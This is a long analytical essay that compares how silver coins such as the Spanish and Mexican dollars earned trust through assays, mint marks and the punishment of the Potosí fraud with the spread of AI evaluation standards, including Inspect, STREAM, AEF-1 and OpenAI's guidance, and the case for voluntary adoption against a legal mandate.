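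Abroad, moneychangers repeated the tests as best they could. They weighed a coin, or rang it on a counter and listened for a dull note. They might cut into it to see whether the inside matched the surface. For a quick test of fineness, they rubbed the coin on a dark stone, called a touchstone, and compared the colour of the streak with streaks from coins of known purity. Chinese dealers also had printed manuals, including two from 1826, to help them tell foreign coins apart. The Lai family, merchants in Fujian, counted their wealth in dollars in their property list for 1803 to 1827, but generally recorded what the dollars weighed as well.

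Chinese dealers stamped coins with small characters or symbols called chopmarks. The usual explanation is that the dealer had tested the coin and found it good, and some accounts add that he would take it back if it turned out to be bad. It is hard to know how far anyone could hold him to that. The mark gave no figure for fineness, and a stranger in the next province might not know whose it was. A forger could also stamp one. Dealers kept adding marks to coins that already had several, which suggests that they did not fully trust one another's marks.

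Judging by prices, a dealer's chopmark seems to have certified only a coin's silver. If it had certified the whole coin, a coin with many marks should have been worth more than a clean one. But by Lu Quansun's account of 1855, people in Fujian and Guangdong paid only for the metal in heavily marked coins, and people around Shanghai refused them. Repeated chopmarking also seems to have gradually obliterated the mint's stamp, which had allowed people to count dollars without weighing them. In an 1856 letter quoted by Irigoin, an American merchant blamed stamping and melting for a large yearly loss of Carolus dollars.

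### The cuts of 1772 and 1786

Histories of the coinage often describe the reductions in fineness of 1772 and 1786 as secret. It is unclear how closely the Crown guarded its orders, but anyone with an assayer could detect the reductions. The assays that Robert Morris used in 1782 had already found about ten grains less silver in the dollar than it contained before 1772. The new royal portrait also made coins struck from 1772 easy to tell from the older ones, which showed the Pillars of Hercules. After the 1786 reduction, only the date distinguished the new coins from the earlier portrait coins.

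Traders in Canton may not have taken the change into account. According to East India Company records that Irigoin cites, in 1796 they rated the portrait dollar at "touch 92", meaning 92 per cent silver, and exchanged it for an equal weight of pure sycee. That was close to the fineness of the coin Spain had stopped making 24 years earlier. The portrait dollar was about 90 per cent silver, so the real premium was 11 or 12 per cent, not the 8.7 per cent in the records. Perhaps the traders' tests were too rough to detect the difference, or perhaps 92 was a customary figure that nobody had revised.

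The two cuts to the dollar's silver content suggest that the coin could keep its good name without careful checking. They removed about 1.5 per cent and 0.7 per cent of the silver, which was hardly enough to justify the price of an assay on a small payment. More importantly, they applied to every American mint, so one new dollar was still as good as another. Users could tolerate a slightly worse coin as long as it was the same everywhere, but they had much more trouble with coins that looked alike and differed in silver content.

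### The fraud at Potosí

The Potosí mines began to fail in the 1620s and 1630s. The ore became poorer, water flooded the workings and the indigenous population that supplied the labour shrank. A handful of silver merchants had lent heavily to the mine owners and also brought the mint nearly all the silver it coined. If the mines could not yield enough silver to repay the loans, copper added to the coins could make up the difference. Lane thinks some of the merchants saw this as a temporary measure to keep the town going until somebody found new ore. The practice turned into a credit bubble that made the merchants extremely rich, at least on paper.

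Enslaved Africans did most of the manual work at the Potosí mint, in six workshops of about 25 people each. Many later testified that their masters had forced them to adulterate the silver late at night and early in the morning, and had threatened to kill them if they talked. The mint in Seville had about twenty smaller workshops and more competing suppliers, which made a secret harder to keep. Town councillors inspected the Potosí mint every year, but many of them owned mines or refineries and were in debt to the silver merchants.

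The accounts also contained signs. In figures collected by Knodell and Vizcarra, the mint's output rose from 28.7 million pesos in the 1630s to 46.1 million in the 1640s, while the region's recorded silver production fell by 17 per cent. Some of the increase was legitimate, because producers were sending a larger share of their silver to be coined. But at Oruro, a mining town that supplied the copper, the price of copper doubled within a few years.

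The Crown had warnings about coin from Potosí. Reports of irregularities go back to 1616, and assays in Seville confirmed them in 1623. In 1633 the Council of the Indies, which governed Spanish America from Madrid, complained that every peso contained at least two reales' worth of copper. Madrid sent inspectors, but they failed because of local politics. Juan de Carvajal y Sande lost his commission in 1635 over alleged favouritism towards one faction of Spanish settlers, and his successor, Juan de Palacios, soon lost his in the same way. A third inspector, Blas Robles de Salcedo, wrote to the viceroy of Peru in 1644 that the matter was too dangerous to pursue, and the viceroy agreed. At about the same time, the viceroy was supporting a knighthood application from Francisco Gómez de la Rocha, the silver merchant whom investigators later identified as the leader of the fraud.

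The size of the loss is uncertain. Irigoin puts it at 15 to 50 per cent of the silver between 1620 and 1650. *El fraude monetario y la expansión de la plata americana* (Santiago Fernández, 2007) reports the official inquiry's finding that coins from Ramírez de Arellano's time as assayer were 62.5 per cent short of silver. Such a coin would have been only about a third silver and should have looked wrong, although the mint routinely whitened the surface of its coins. In 1643, tests at Genoa found some Peruvian coins just over 7 per cent short. The fraud grew over time and the batches varied, so each figure could be right for the coins it describes.

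Estimates of the profit are harder to believe. The inquiry put it at 472,000 pesos. Knodell and Vizcarra calculate between 284,000 and 1.14 million for the 1640s, assuming the cheats took no more than 14 per cent of the silver, the most they could take without the coins looking wrong. But 14 per cent of 46 million pesos is over six million. Even if only a quarter of the coins were bad, the missing silver would have been worth about 1.6 million, and bribes and copper can hardly have cost most of that.

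### What the buyers could do

Foreign buyers reacted years before the Crown brought the fraud under control. They could assay the coins that reached them and read the initials, even though they had no access to the mint's books.

| Year | Place | What people did | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1641 | Flanders | Authorities banned the import of suspect coins | Santiago Fernández |
| 1646 | France | The monetary court acted to keep Potosí coins out | Santiago Fernández |
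| 1647 | Surat, India | Merchants discounted Potosí coins against those of Mexico and Seville | Irigoin |
| 1648 | Milan and Genoa | Authorities banned Peruvian coins | Santiago Fernández |
| 1650 | Genoa | Bankers began writing bills payable in pieces of eight "except those of Peru" | Santiago Fernández |
| 1652 | Barcelona | The city, in revolt against Spain, set rates for Mexican and Seville coins and refused Peruvian ones | Santiago Fernández |
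| 1652 | Boston | The colony opened a mint, which turned Potosí pesos into shillings | Knodell and Vizcarra |

These responses greatly limited the damage. Buyers in Surat and Barcelona kept accepting the Spanish dollar because they could use the mint's letter to reject only one town's coins. The people who could not refuse the debased coin probably lost the most. Mine workers at Potosí received their wages in it, while some merchants in Lima insisted on payment in silver bars.

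Boston went furthest by replacing the coin, but its new mint was also unverified. The colony's government could not assay the shillings that its mintmaster, John Hull, produced. For much of the period, the only two silversmiths in town were Hull and his partner at the mint. Hull seems to have been honest, and Knodell and Vizcarra explain why honesty was in his interest. He earned most of his wealth by trading across the Atlantic, lending money and owning shares in ships. A bad shilling might have escaped notice in Boston, but an assayer in London could have exposed it and ruined his credit everywhere. The officers at Potosí, who had much more silver to steal, apparently risked much less outside the mint.

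### What only the Crown could do

Buyers could not enter the mint, protect a witness or remove an assayer, but their power to refuse a coin gave the Crown a strong reason to act. Spain paid its armies through Genoese and Portuguese bankers, and Lane argues that the war effort could have collapsed if those bankers had rejected American silver.

In 1647 a special committee in Madrid chose Francisco de Nestares Marín, a former prosecutor for the Inquisition, to clean up the mint. The king also made him president of the regional high court so that he could impose death sentences without obstruction. He reached Potosí in December 1648. Gregorio de la Cruz and Juan Flores, two enslaved men who had escaped, gave him his first evidence. Earlier inspectors had ignored people like them, and some witnesses who had tried to speak may have been murdered.

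Nestares Marín at first wanted a settlement and demanded 500,000 pesos from Rocha, who refused. Nestares Marín said that Rocha then persuaded an enslaved servant to put a mercury compound in his food. The executioner garrotted Rocha on 25 January 1650 and Ramírez de Arellano four weeks later.

Restoring the coinage was harder than punishing the men who had debased it. Years of debased money had pushed up prices in Potosí, and mine owners said they could not afford to have silver coined at the legal standard. Nestares Marín made a small concession, so the first reformed coins were about 91 per cent silver instead of 93, and often too light. This time an outside check worked. Miguel de Rojas, the chief assayer in Lima, tested coins picked at random from Potosí's output, and the new viceroy used the results to demand the full standard. Nestares Marín replied that silver production would stop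 unless the Crown gave up an old tax of 1.5 per cent, and the Crown gave it up.

In October 1650 the Crown ordered the old coins withdrawn, offering owners six reales of silver for each coin of eight, or whatever the silver in it yielded when melted and recoined. Either way the public bore most of the loss. Royal offices in South America also stamped a crown on many of the coins made between 1649 and 1652, to show that they were now worth seven and a half reales. Sedwick's guide for collectors, *The 1649-52 Countermarked Shield-Type Coinage of Potosí, Bolivia*, lists 44 designs of this stamp, and nobody knows which office used which. The lasting remedy was a new design with the Pillars of Hercules, which Madrid ordered in 1651 so that anyone could tell a new Peruvian coin from an old one.

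Even so, confidence took a long time to return. In 1653 a royal order declared the new coins good and told everyone to accept them, but traders in Acapulco refused them the next year. Then, after divers recovered genuine new coins that the sea had discoloured in a shipwreck, forgers mixed in dull-looking fakes made with tin and copper. Dutch merchants seem to have trusted Peruvian coin again by the early 1660s, but in 1683 the city of New York still valued it at five shillings, while other Spanish dollars of the same weight passed at six. According to Santiago Fernández, Genoese bills payable in Madrid excluded Peruvian dollars until 1686, about 36 years after the executions.

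### The mints multiply

Potosí had been one bad mint in a system with several good ones, but after 1808 the system itself broke up. Napoleon's army invaded Spain, Charles IV gave up the throne, and his heir, Ferdinand VII, became a prisoner in France. The American mints no longer had a government that could hold them all to one specification, or a current royal portrait to copy. Some kept using the old dies, so some dollars dated after 1808 show the head of Charles IV, who no longer reigned.

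From 1810, rebellion in Mexico cut the roads to the capital, and Spanish officials allowed six provincial mints to open. Irigoin's *Gresham on horseback* quotes the head of the Mexico City mint, who warned in 1813 that allowing these mints would break the only bond between the provinces and the capital. More mints opened with independence in 1821, and by the 1840s Mexico had ten. Between 1824 and 1856, the Mexico City mint struck 65 million silver pesos, and the others struck 365 million.

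Governments at war needed revenue, and mints could provide it. In what is now Colombia, royalist troops carried a minting press on horseback from Popayán to Quito to make coins for their pay. Later the republic struck coins of 67 and even 54 per cent silver and backdated them to 1821, the year of a law that had promised to restore the colonial standard. Bolivia lowered the silver content of its small coins in 1829 but did not change the peso at first. Debased coins made up about 5 per cent of its coinage in the 1830s, 40 per cent in the 1850s and all of it in the 1860s.

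The legal dollar weighed 27.06 grams, but during the Mexican war of independence an emergency coin from Chihuahua weighed 26.04, one from Real de Catorce weighed 32.01 and a rebel coin from Guerrero weighed 19.04. The Real de Catorce coin was overweight, which suggests poor control more than greed. Whether the cause was theft or bad workmanship, users could no longer tell how much silver they had by counting dollars.

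The mint's initials still helped somewhat. United States Mint officials reported in 1835 that recent Mexican dollars tended to depart from the standard, but that the problem was almost entirely confined to the provincial mints. In China, coins from Guadalajara were notably less popular than other Mexican ones. But by 1830 a merchant had to keep track of a dozen or more mints, some of which changed their standard from year to year, whereas a merchant in 1650 had to remember to avoid coins from Peru. Some coins made with colonial dies in Chile, Bolivia and Peru also looked much like the old dollar and sold at a discount in Asia.

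### Why China stopped importing silver

From the mid-1820s China's silver imports fell to almost nothing, and silver began to leave the country. Prices in silver dropped, and people who earned copper coins found it harder to pay taxes due in silver. Historians call this slump the Daoguang Depression, after the emperor who reigned from 1820 to 1850.

The traditional explanation for China's loss of silver is that it paid for opium. Opium imports had been 2,000 to 4,000 chests a year in the 1810s, and they grew more than twentyfold during Daoguang's reign. But the historian Man-houng Lin noticed that China imported even more opium in the late nineteenth century, when silver was flowing back in. In *China Upside Down* (2006), as Irigoin reports, Lin argued that the supply of silver had failed. The wars of independence damaged the mines of Spanish America just when China's silver imports collapsed,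 and China sold less tea and silk because foreign demand was weak.

Irigoin accepts Lin's dates but rejects the cause. Mexican output fell far from its peak of about 24 million pesos a year in the 1790s, but coinage still averaged 13 million a year from 1824 to 1856. China had imported about four million a year around 1800 and eight million a year when imports peaked. Irigoin argues that silver was plentiful, but Chinese buyers no longer wanted the coins it came in because they were no longer uniform after independence. Foreign merchants turned to opium as another means of payment, and opium imports surged only after silver imports had dropped.

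This is a good answer to the claim that silver had run out, but a weaker one to a milder version of Lin's argument, in which silver became scarce enough for other buyers to outbid the Chinese. Mexico's 13 million pesos had to supply Europe, the United States and Mexico itself as well as China.

According to Irigoin, Richard von Glahn places the cause inside China, arguing that private business had always driven the country's demand for silver and that disturbances in the domestic market reduced that demand. A country in a depression does need less money, but a drop in demand alone should have made silver cheaper. Instead, the price of a tael of silver rose from 1,267 copper coins in 1821 to more than 2,000 in the 1850s. Provincial mints were debasing the copper coins, which explains some of the rise but probably not enough to hide a large fall in the value of silver.

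The copper price is also a problem for Lin. It had already risen 35 per cent between 1805 and 1821, when silver imports were increasing, so a shortage of imported silver cannot explain that part of the rise.

The coins of Mexico City are a weak point in Irigoin's explanation. If the American assays of 1835 were right, the mint there was still making sound dollars, about two million a year on average. Chinese merchants could read mint marks and had manuals to help them, so it is unclear why they did not import these coins and leave the rest. Sorting mixed shipments may have been too much trouble, or the new Mexican eagle may have put people off regardless of the silver's quality. In the second case, the problem would be unfamiliarity as much as quality. Another difficulty is that the coins of the new republics passed more easily than Spanish ones in Ningbo in 1842.

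### The Mexican dollar recovers

By the mid-1850s the Mexican government had regained some control of its coinage by leasing the mints to private companies, many of them foreign. It leased out the Mexico City mint in 1847 and the others in the following decades. Private operators had ruined the coinage at Potosí, so private management cannot have been the deciding factor in either case. The later companies may have had more reason to be careful, because Chinese buyers were already discounting bad coin according to which mint had made it, but there is little direct evidence of how the companies ran the mints.

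The Mexican dollar became reliable, and China began importing silver again. Irigoin takes this as support for the argument about quality, and the timing fits well. But the supply had also grown, with Mexico coining about 16 million pesos a year in the early 1850s, up from 11 million in the late 1820s. Lin could fairly point to this increase, and to the better sales of tea and silk later in the century. The recovery shows that a sound coin could win Chinese buyers back, but not that bad coin was the main reason they had left. Most likely, silver became both scarcer and less uniform, and China was unusually exposed to the lack of uniformity because it could not remake the coins it received.

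### Why the United States suffered less

Americans had depended on the same coin, and their merchants handled most of the silver that went to China. In *The end of a silver era* (2009), Irigoin attributes much of the difference between the two countries to their institutions. The United States had ways to manage the effects at home, while the Chinese empire had no monetary authority that could do so.

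The American mint assayed foreign coins, and the Treasury sent the results to Congress. A Philadelphia merchant offered a Colombian peso could learn that some were worth 75 cents and others up to 95. One expert test served thousands of people, whereas in China each moneychanger had to test coins for himself and his customers. If nobody wanted the peso as a coin, its owner could sell it as silver, and the mint could turn it into American money. The mint struck no silver dollars for most of this period, but it struck many half-dollars.

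Banks reduced the need for coin. Americans could make many payments with banknotes or by transferring deposits, and Atlantic merchants settled accounts with bills of exchange, which are written orders to pay a sum at a later date. These bills were little used in most of Europe's trade with China, where silver coin had no real substitute.

Chinese rents and debts were often stated in Carolus dollars, which nobody could make any more. Irigoin compares this to a modern country that uses American dollars for large contracts. When Argentina restricted access to dollars in 2012, people hoarded them, and the dollar prices of houses fell. A shortage of one trusted coin may similarly have pushed down prices in China, even in deals where no coins changed hands.

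The comparison probably makes the United States look better than it should. American banks had their own disasters, including the panic of 1837, when they stopped exchanging their notes for coin. And a silver mint would not have prevented China's copper currency from failing or stopped the enormous Taiping rebellion from breaking out in 1850. But it would have let people turn doubtful foreign coins into money they trusted. Chinese provinces began striking their own silver dollars in the late 1880s, and made them equal to the Mexican dollar.

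## The case for spread by voluntary adoption

When Chinese provinces began to strike silver dollars, they matched a foreign coin that people already used, without any foreign government forcing them to. Supporters of voluntary AI standards expect developers and evaluators to adopt common testing methods for a similar reason, to save themselves trouble.

These supporters point to different problems. The Frontier Model Forum, a non-profit supported by Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and other developers, noted in *Third-Party Assessments* (2025) that outside assessors' results are hard to compare because they lack technical standards and so design their studies differently. McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025) pointed out in *STREAM (ChemBio)* that developers write up their safety tests under commercial deadlines, and argued that a shared format would make reporting "more efficient and reliable".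 NAAIMES (2026), the network of public institutes whose guidance AISI announced, expects businesses and governments to need good evaluators when they decide how to adopt AI.

Scale AI, which sells testing, made the argument about duplicated work when the American AI Safety Institute chose it as an evaluator. In *first independent model evaluator for the USAISI*, the company promised that developers of any size could use its service and that governments would not need to build their own testing facilities.

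This explains why a standard would be useful once it existed, but it will spread voluntarily only if each new user makes joining more worthwhile for the next. The clearest example of this effect is in software.

### Software for running tests

Anyone who writes a test for an AI model also needs software that gives the model its instructions, carries out the commands it issues, stops it when it runs out of time and scores the result. Inspect, which AISI released as open source in May 2024, does all of this.

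A task in Inspect has separate parts for the questions, the "solver" that works on them and the scorer. In a programming test, for instance, the question might be an instruction to repair a broken program inside a sealed-off virtual computer. The solver repeatedly passes the model's commands to that computer and returns the output until the model stops. The scorer then runs the repaired program and records a pass or a fail. Inspect logs every step. Because the parts are separate, an evaluator can swap in another model or a better solver without rewriting the questions.

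METR had published a format of its own, the Task Standard, a few months earlier. In this format, one file specifies how to set up the computer for a family of related tasks, what to tell the model and, usually, how to score the outcome. METR wanted one group to be able to write tasks and another to run them with its own tools. METR's own tool for running them was a platform called Vivaria.

Portability is where the network effect comes in. Suppose five teams write tests in five formats and each wants to run all the others' tests. Each team must convert the work of four others, which makes

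5 × 4 = 20 conversions.

A sixth team adds ten more conversions, five to run the other teams' tests and five to let them run its own. If the first five already share a format, the sixth converts its tests once and can then exchange tests with all of them. *n* teams need *n*(*n* − 1) conversions without a common format and at most *n* with one, so the saving grows faster than the number of teams.

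METR eventually moved its best-known measurement, the time horizon, from Vivaria to Inspect, according to OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026). The time horizon is the length of task, in human working time, that a model can complete with a given reliability. The move took some work, because METR also enlarged its set of tasks and had to retest models on the new setup to keep the scores comparable. The foreign merchants of Shanghai had a similar job in 1857, when they moved their accounts from Carolus dollars to taels.

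METR's switch is good evidence of voluntary adoption, because METR had built its own working software and no law obliged it to give that up. But METR is only one organisation, and an evaluator gives up much less by switching software than a developer does by agreeing to publish an awkward result.

AISI also encouraged the use of Inspect by requiring contributors to use it. *Autonomous Systems Evaluation Standard*, by Black, Arbeid and colleagues, sets out what an outside team must do before AISI will add a test to its collection for autonomous AI systems. The test must run in Inspect, follow a template and be scored automatically. The team must show that a leading model or a person has completed at least one example, and must check the logs of a model's attempt for faults in the tools. The team must also include a "canary", a unique string of characters that can later reveal whether the files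 have ended up in a model's training data. An AISI reviewer then decides whether to accept the test.

In return, AISI takes over most of the maintenance. Nobody has to offer AISI a test, but anyone who does must use its format, much as a Chinese merchant who wanted to pay customs duty had to bring money the officials would accept. The accepted tests go into a private collection, so the format can spread while the questions stay secret.

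A common format doesn't make a test good. A badly designed test will run in Inspect as smoothly as a well-designed one, and AISI's minimum of one completed example is a low bar. Black and colleagues recommend several steps that would do more for quality, such as asking an expert how they would approach the task and making the task hard enough to stay useful for a year or two, but these are optional.

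### Rules for outside testing

Written procedures have multiplied since 2025, and it is much harder to tell whether anyone follows them.

The Frontier Model Forum's report sorts outside assessments into three kinds by purpose. In confirmation, the outsider checks the developer's own work, perhaps by rerunning the same tests or by asking whether questions about laboratory protocols really measure the skill that a weapon-maker would lack. In a robustness assessment, the outsider uses its own methods, which may include attacks on the model's safeguards. In supplementation, the outsider provides expertise that the developer's staff lack, such as knowledge of viruses.

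The vocabulary is useful because "independent experts assessed the model" could refer to any of the three. But the forum presented it as describing what its members did or were considering. It wrote that members often differed in their aims and approaches, and it did not ask any of them to change.

OpenAI's guidance, published on 29 May 2026, is closer to a set of instructions. OpenAI wants evaluators to state which of three claims a test is meant to support: that a model can do something, that its safeguards withstand a given kind of attack, or that one model outperforms another. It then wants them to describe the test setup and budget, and to explain how they checked for anything that might have distorted the score.

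A model's test results can depend heavily on its budget of tokens, the small chunks of text it reads and writes. When AISI raised the budget from 10 million to 100 million tokens in tests on simulated cyberattacks, performance improved by up to 59 per cent and was still rising at the top of the range.

OpenAI's three claims also need different procedures. To compare two models fairly, an evaluator should give both the same budget and setup, or the same small set of setups, but to find the most that one model can do, the evaluator should use whatever setup suits that model best. No single setup will reliably work for both purposes, so a universal procedure for AI testing is probably unachievable. Evaluators could still agree to always state the claim, the setup and the budget, which is roughly what OpenAI recommends.

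A broader group produced the Evals-Consensus guidance of June 2026. *2026 June "AI Evaluation" Digest* (AI Evaluation Digest, 2026) reports that the organisers held a public consultation and used the Delphi method, in which experts answer questions over several rounds, revising their answers after seeing a summary of the group's. The guidance covers how to build, document, maintain, use and report evaluations. Individuals and organisations in many countries signed a statement supporting it. The signatures show that people in several sectors support the idea of common practices, but not that any of them has changed how they test.

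AEF-1, a standard from the AI Evaluator Forum, deals with the evaluator more than the test. An evaluator that follows AEF-1 confirms that it is not controlled by the developer, discloses conflicts of interest and fills in a checklist for readers. Transluce, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, founded and chairs the forum. Its *Governance* page dates AEF-1 to 4 December 2025.

There is some evidence that AEF-1 was being used. *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators*, the AI Evaluator Forum's open letter of September 2026, points to early adoption by Transluce, METR and SecureBio, a group that works on biological risks. METR also completed the checklist for its assessment of Anthropic, published in November 2026. All three adopters are evaluators, and one of them leads the body that wrote the standard, so AEF-1 had so far spread mainly among those already inclined to use it.

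More than a hundred people, all in a personal capacity, signed the letter calling on every leading developer to let independent evaluators work inside the company. It opened by welcoming similar calls from the companies and linked to posts by Elon Musk and the heads of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft. Some action has followed. *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (Huo, 2026) reports that Anthropic and OpenAI are expanding their work with outsiders, although doubts remain about the science and the evaluators' independence. The title of Brookings' *In AI evaluation, access is not evidence* (2026) implies that letting evaluators in is only a start.

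### Reports and benchmarks

STREAM, the reporting standard that McCaslin and colleagues proposed in August 2025, covers tests of whether a model could help someone make chemical or biological weapons. It is a list of questions about a developer's published report, in six groups:

| Group | An example of what the report should state |
|---|---|
| Relevance to the threat | What result would rule a dangerous capability in or out |
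| Construction and scoring | How many questions the test has and who or what graded them |
| Elicitation | Which version of the model took the test, with which safeguards on |
| The model's performance | How many times the test was run and how uncertain the score is |
| Comparison | How well people did, or why no human comparison was possible |
| Interpretation | What evidence would have proved the conclusion wrong |

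STREAM grades the report, not the quality of the test, so a developer could run a poor test, describe it perfectly and score well. The details in a report still matter. For its report on the o3 model, OpenAI used ProtocolQA, a published test about laboratory procedures, but replaced the multiple-choice answers with open-ended ones. This made the test harder and more realistic, but it also meant that nobody could sensibly compare the new score with older ones without knowing about the change.

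Some details could help someone make a weapon. McCaslin and colleagues suggest that developers leave these out of the public report, show them to an independent body such as a government institute, and publish a statement from that body. Assayers' marks on silver bars served a similar purpose, since a buyer could see the result and the name of the person responsible for it without seeing the test.

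Use of STREAM is hard to measure. The paper proposing it found little consistency in the details that developers gave, and no widely used standard for them to follow. A year later, *Evaluation Cards* (2026) took a broader measure. It collected 101,843 results for 5,816 models on 635 benchmarks, and found that developers reported inconsistent sets of tests. The results cover less than 3 per cent of the roughly 3.7 million possible pairings of model and benchmark. Many of those pairings would be pointless, such as testing a small translation model on advanced chemistry, but a buyer who wants to compare two models will often find that they have few tests in common.

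The largest developers have at times converged on a benchmark without anyone telling them to. Academic researchers released MMLU, a multiple-choice test in 57 subjects from law to astronomy, in 2020. OpenAI reported an MMLU score for GPT-4 in March 2023, Google reported one for Gemini that December, and Anthropic reported one for Claude 3 in March 2024. Readers would have wondered why a company left it out, and MMLU is about as close as AI testing has come to a shared unit of account like the Spanish dollar.

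The scores were less comparable than they looked. Google announced 90.0 per cent for Gemini Ultra against 86.4 per cent for GPT-4. But Gemini Ultra's score came from 32 attempts at each question, with a rule for choosing among the answers, while GPT-4 had answered after being given five sample questions. Google also published Gemini Ultra's score under GPT-4's conditions, which was 83.7 per cent and lower than GPT-4's, but most people remembered the 90.0 per cent.

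MMLU also had faults that its popularity did not correct. In 2026, according to AI Evaluation Digest, researchers at Google DeepMind found 740 near-duplicates among its questions, including 78 that appeared under both "clinical knowledge" and "college medicine". By then the best models scored so high that the test barely separated them, and developers had moved on to harder tests. A test can spread through familiarity alone, as the Carolus dollar partly did, without a shared procedure for taking it.

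### Why anyone would bother

A merchant in Canton took familiar dollars because he could pass them on easily and because he would lose money on a bad coin, which made him careful about what he accepted. AI developers and evaluators face similar pressures to adopt a familiar standard, but only unevenly.

Convenience encourages adoption much as it did for the merchant. An evaluator who uses Inspect benefits directly, because they can exchange tests with others who use it. With reporting, the developer does the work and its readers get most of the benefit. For that reason alone, we would expect shared software to spread faster than full reports, and so far it seems to have.

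Customers of AI companies, like the merchants who used the dollar, have a reason to want a common standard. A bank that buys an unreliable model will suffer for it, so it should want reliability tests that let it compare suppliers. It has much less reason to pay for a test of whether the model could help a stranger make a pathogen. Customer demand may therefore produce good common tests of the qualities customers want in a model, but leave testing for the most dangerous capabilities to somebody else.

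An insurer could fill part of that gap, since it pays when a model harms people who never bought the model, provided that the developer is legally liable and the policy covers the harm. If insurers charged less to developers who followed AEF-1 or STREAM, even developers with no interest in safety would have a financial reason to follow those standards. Rajiv Dattani, a co-founder of the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, signed the AI Evaluator Forum's letter, but one signature falls far short of insurers offering such discounts. Insurers also cannot price a loss large enough to bankrupt them, and the tests for dangerous capabilities concern disasters on that scale.

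Governments can promote a standard through what they buy, without passing a law that binds everyone. When Congress demanded money from the states in Spanish dollars, it gave people a reason to want dollars. A government that refused to buy any model without a STREAM report would do something similar, and a developer could still choose not to sell to it. Scale AI's arrangement with the American institute required less. The institute would help create the tests and Scale would run them, but each developer could choose whether the government saw its results, and one with a bad result would have an obvious reason to keep it private.

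That leaves reputation, and how well it deters cheating depends on how likely someone is to find out. It kept John Hull honest when he minted shillings in Boston, because an assayer in London could have exposed a bad one. McCaslin and colleagues give examples of companies that misled the public about safety for years. Volkswagen manipulated emissions tests on its diesel cars, and Merck obscured worrying data about its painkiller Vioxx for five years before the drug came off the market. Both companies had valuable reputations, but this did not restrain them while outsiders could not see what they were doing.

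### Who writes the rules

Rumman Chowdhury, who runs the testing organisation Humane Intelligence, described the standard practice at a Stanford workshop as one in which "companies write their own tests and they grade themselves". Chowdhury's objection, as set out in Stanford HAI's *Strengthening AI Accountability Through Better Third Party Evaluations*, is that this can bias the results and also hold back standardisation. It applies to some of the documents above more than others:

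| Document | Who drafted it | Evidence of use |
|---|---|---|
| Inspect (2024) | A British government institute | METR moved its time-horizon tests to it |
| *Third-Party Assessments* (August 2025) | A body that developers support | Describes what members already did or were considering |
| STREAM (August 2025) | Researchers at METR, SecureBio, GovAI and Stanford, and one independent | Unclear |
| AEF-1 (December 2025) | A forum of evaluators | METR, Transluce and SecureBio |
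| OpenAI's guidance (May 2026) | OpenAI | OpenAI asks its own evaluators to follow parts of it |
| Evals-Consensus (June 2026) | Experts, after a public consultation | Signatures |

Developers wrote only two of the six, although the 23 experts McCaslin and colleagues consulted included people at AI companies. In their defence, the developers say that their staff know the systems best and that they are sharing experience rather than imposing rules. The Frontier Model Forum invited criticism of its report and wrote that proper standards did not yet exist.

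Less than six weeks later, however, the Frontier Model Forum (2025) wrote to NIST, the American standards agency, which was drafting a standard for testing AI. It recommended that NIST draw on the forum's own reports, among other emerging practices, and then submit the draft to the main international standards bodies. NIST had asked for comments, and there was nothing improper in this, but it shows how a description of companies' current practices can become the standard they are expected to meet.

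Drafting seems to matter most where a rule would burden the developer. For example, two positions that both count as support for third-party evaluation differ on how much access assessors should get. The forum's report recommended giving them "only the minimum information necessary". Thirteen months later, the AI Evaluator Forum asked in a letter for the same access as a company's senior staff, except to sensitive data about customers and other third parties.

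OpenAI's guidance is a more mixed case. OpenAI asks evaluators of its models' capabilities to include at least a run with Codex, its own coding tool. In a test for dangerous capabilities, this goes against the company's interest, because a better tool brings out more of what the model can do and makes it look more dangerous. But OpenAI also suggests Codex as a common setup for comparing coding models from different companies. Codex is open-source, so anyone can inspect it, but a rival might reasonably suspect that it suits OpenAI's models best.

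Rules written by evaluators have problems too. Bak-Coleman (2026), in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2*, looked for loopholes in AEF-1. One checklist question is whether evaluation staff "simultaneously work for" the developer or a direct competitor, which lets through anyone who left last month or has a job offer pending. Medical and scientific journals usually ask about the past few years. In METR's November assessment of Anthropic, one evaluator was discussing a job with the company, yet METR correctly answered "No." METR disclosed the talks, and Bak-Coleman cites its disclosures, but someone who read only the checklist answer would have missed them.

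Bak-Coleman also found that AEF-1 bars the company under test from controlling the evaluator but does not expressly bar a competitor from doing so. In November 2026, OpenAI named the research company Goodfire as one of its embedded assessors. Anthropic had invested in Goodfire the year before. No public evidence shows that Anthropic has any control over Goodfire, and AEF-1 would require Goodfire to disclose the stake if Anthropic still holds it. The councillors who inspected the Potosí mint each year had broadly similar ties, since many owed money to the merchants who supplied its silver.

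Foreign merchants had no part in drafting the Spanish dollar's specification, but this did them little harm because they could assay the coin and refuse it. People who rely on AI safety claims are in a weaker position, because the companies either run the tests or choose who does. The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) starts from this problem and proposes a separate body to accredit evaluators and arrange their funding, so that an evaluator's next contract would no longer depend on pleasing the developer it had just tested.

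## The case for a legal mandate

Even an accredited evaluator with secure funding would need the developer's permission to test a model before its release, and the developer would decide how long the test lasted and how much the evaluator saw. Supporters of a mandate want the law to settle some of these questions because they expect developers to settle them in their own favour.

### Who bears the loss

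A merchant who took a debased dollar bore the loss himself, unless he could pass the coin on. But if a criminal uses a model to shut down a hospital's computers, much of the harm falls on patients who never chose the model and could not have tested it.

An example with invented numbers shows why this matters. Suppose a new model has a 1 per cent chance of containing a fault that would do $10 billion of damage. The expected damage is

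0.01 × $10 billion = $100 million.

A test that is certain to find the fault costs $2 million and delays the release by a month, which costs the developer another $40 million in sales. The developer expects to bear only 5 per cent of any damage, through lawsuits and lost customers. Testing therefore saves it $5 million and costs it $42 million, so it skips the test. Counting everyone's losses, the test is worth at least $58 million more than it costs. (Some of the lost sales would go to rivals, so the true cost of the delay is below $40 million.)

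Without a legal mandate, a developer would pay for a coding test that could help sales, but not for a safety test that could delay a release.

Competition adds to the problem. A developer that waits a month on its own may lose customers to a rival, but it loses far fewer if every rival has to wait too. So it could sincerely want a mandatory test and still decline to run the test alone. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) warned that commercial incentives can spur a "race to the bottom". Dario Amodei runs Anthropic, so he has both a stake in the matter and some experience of it.

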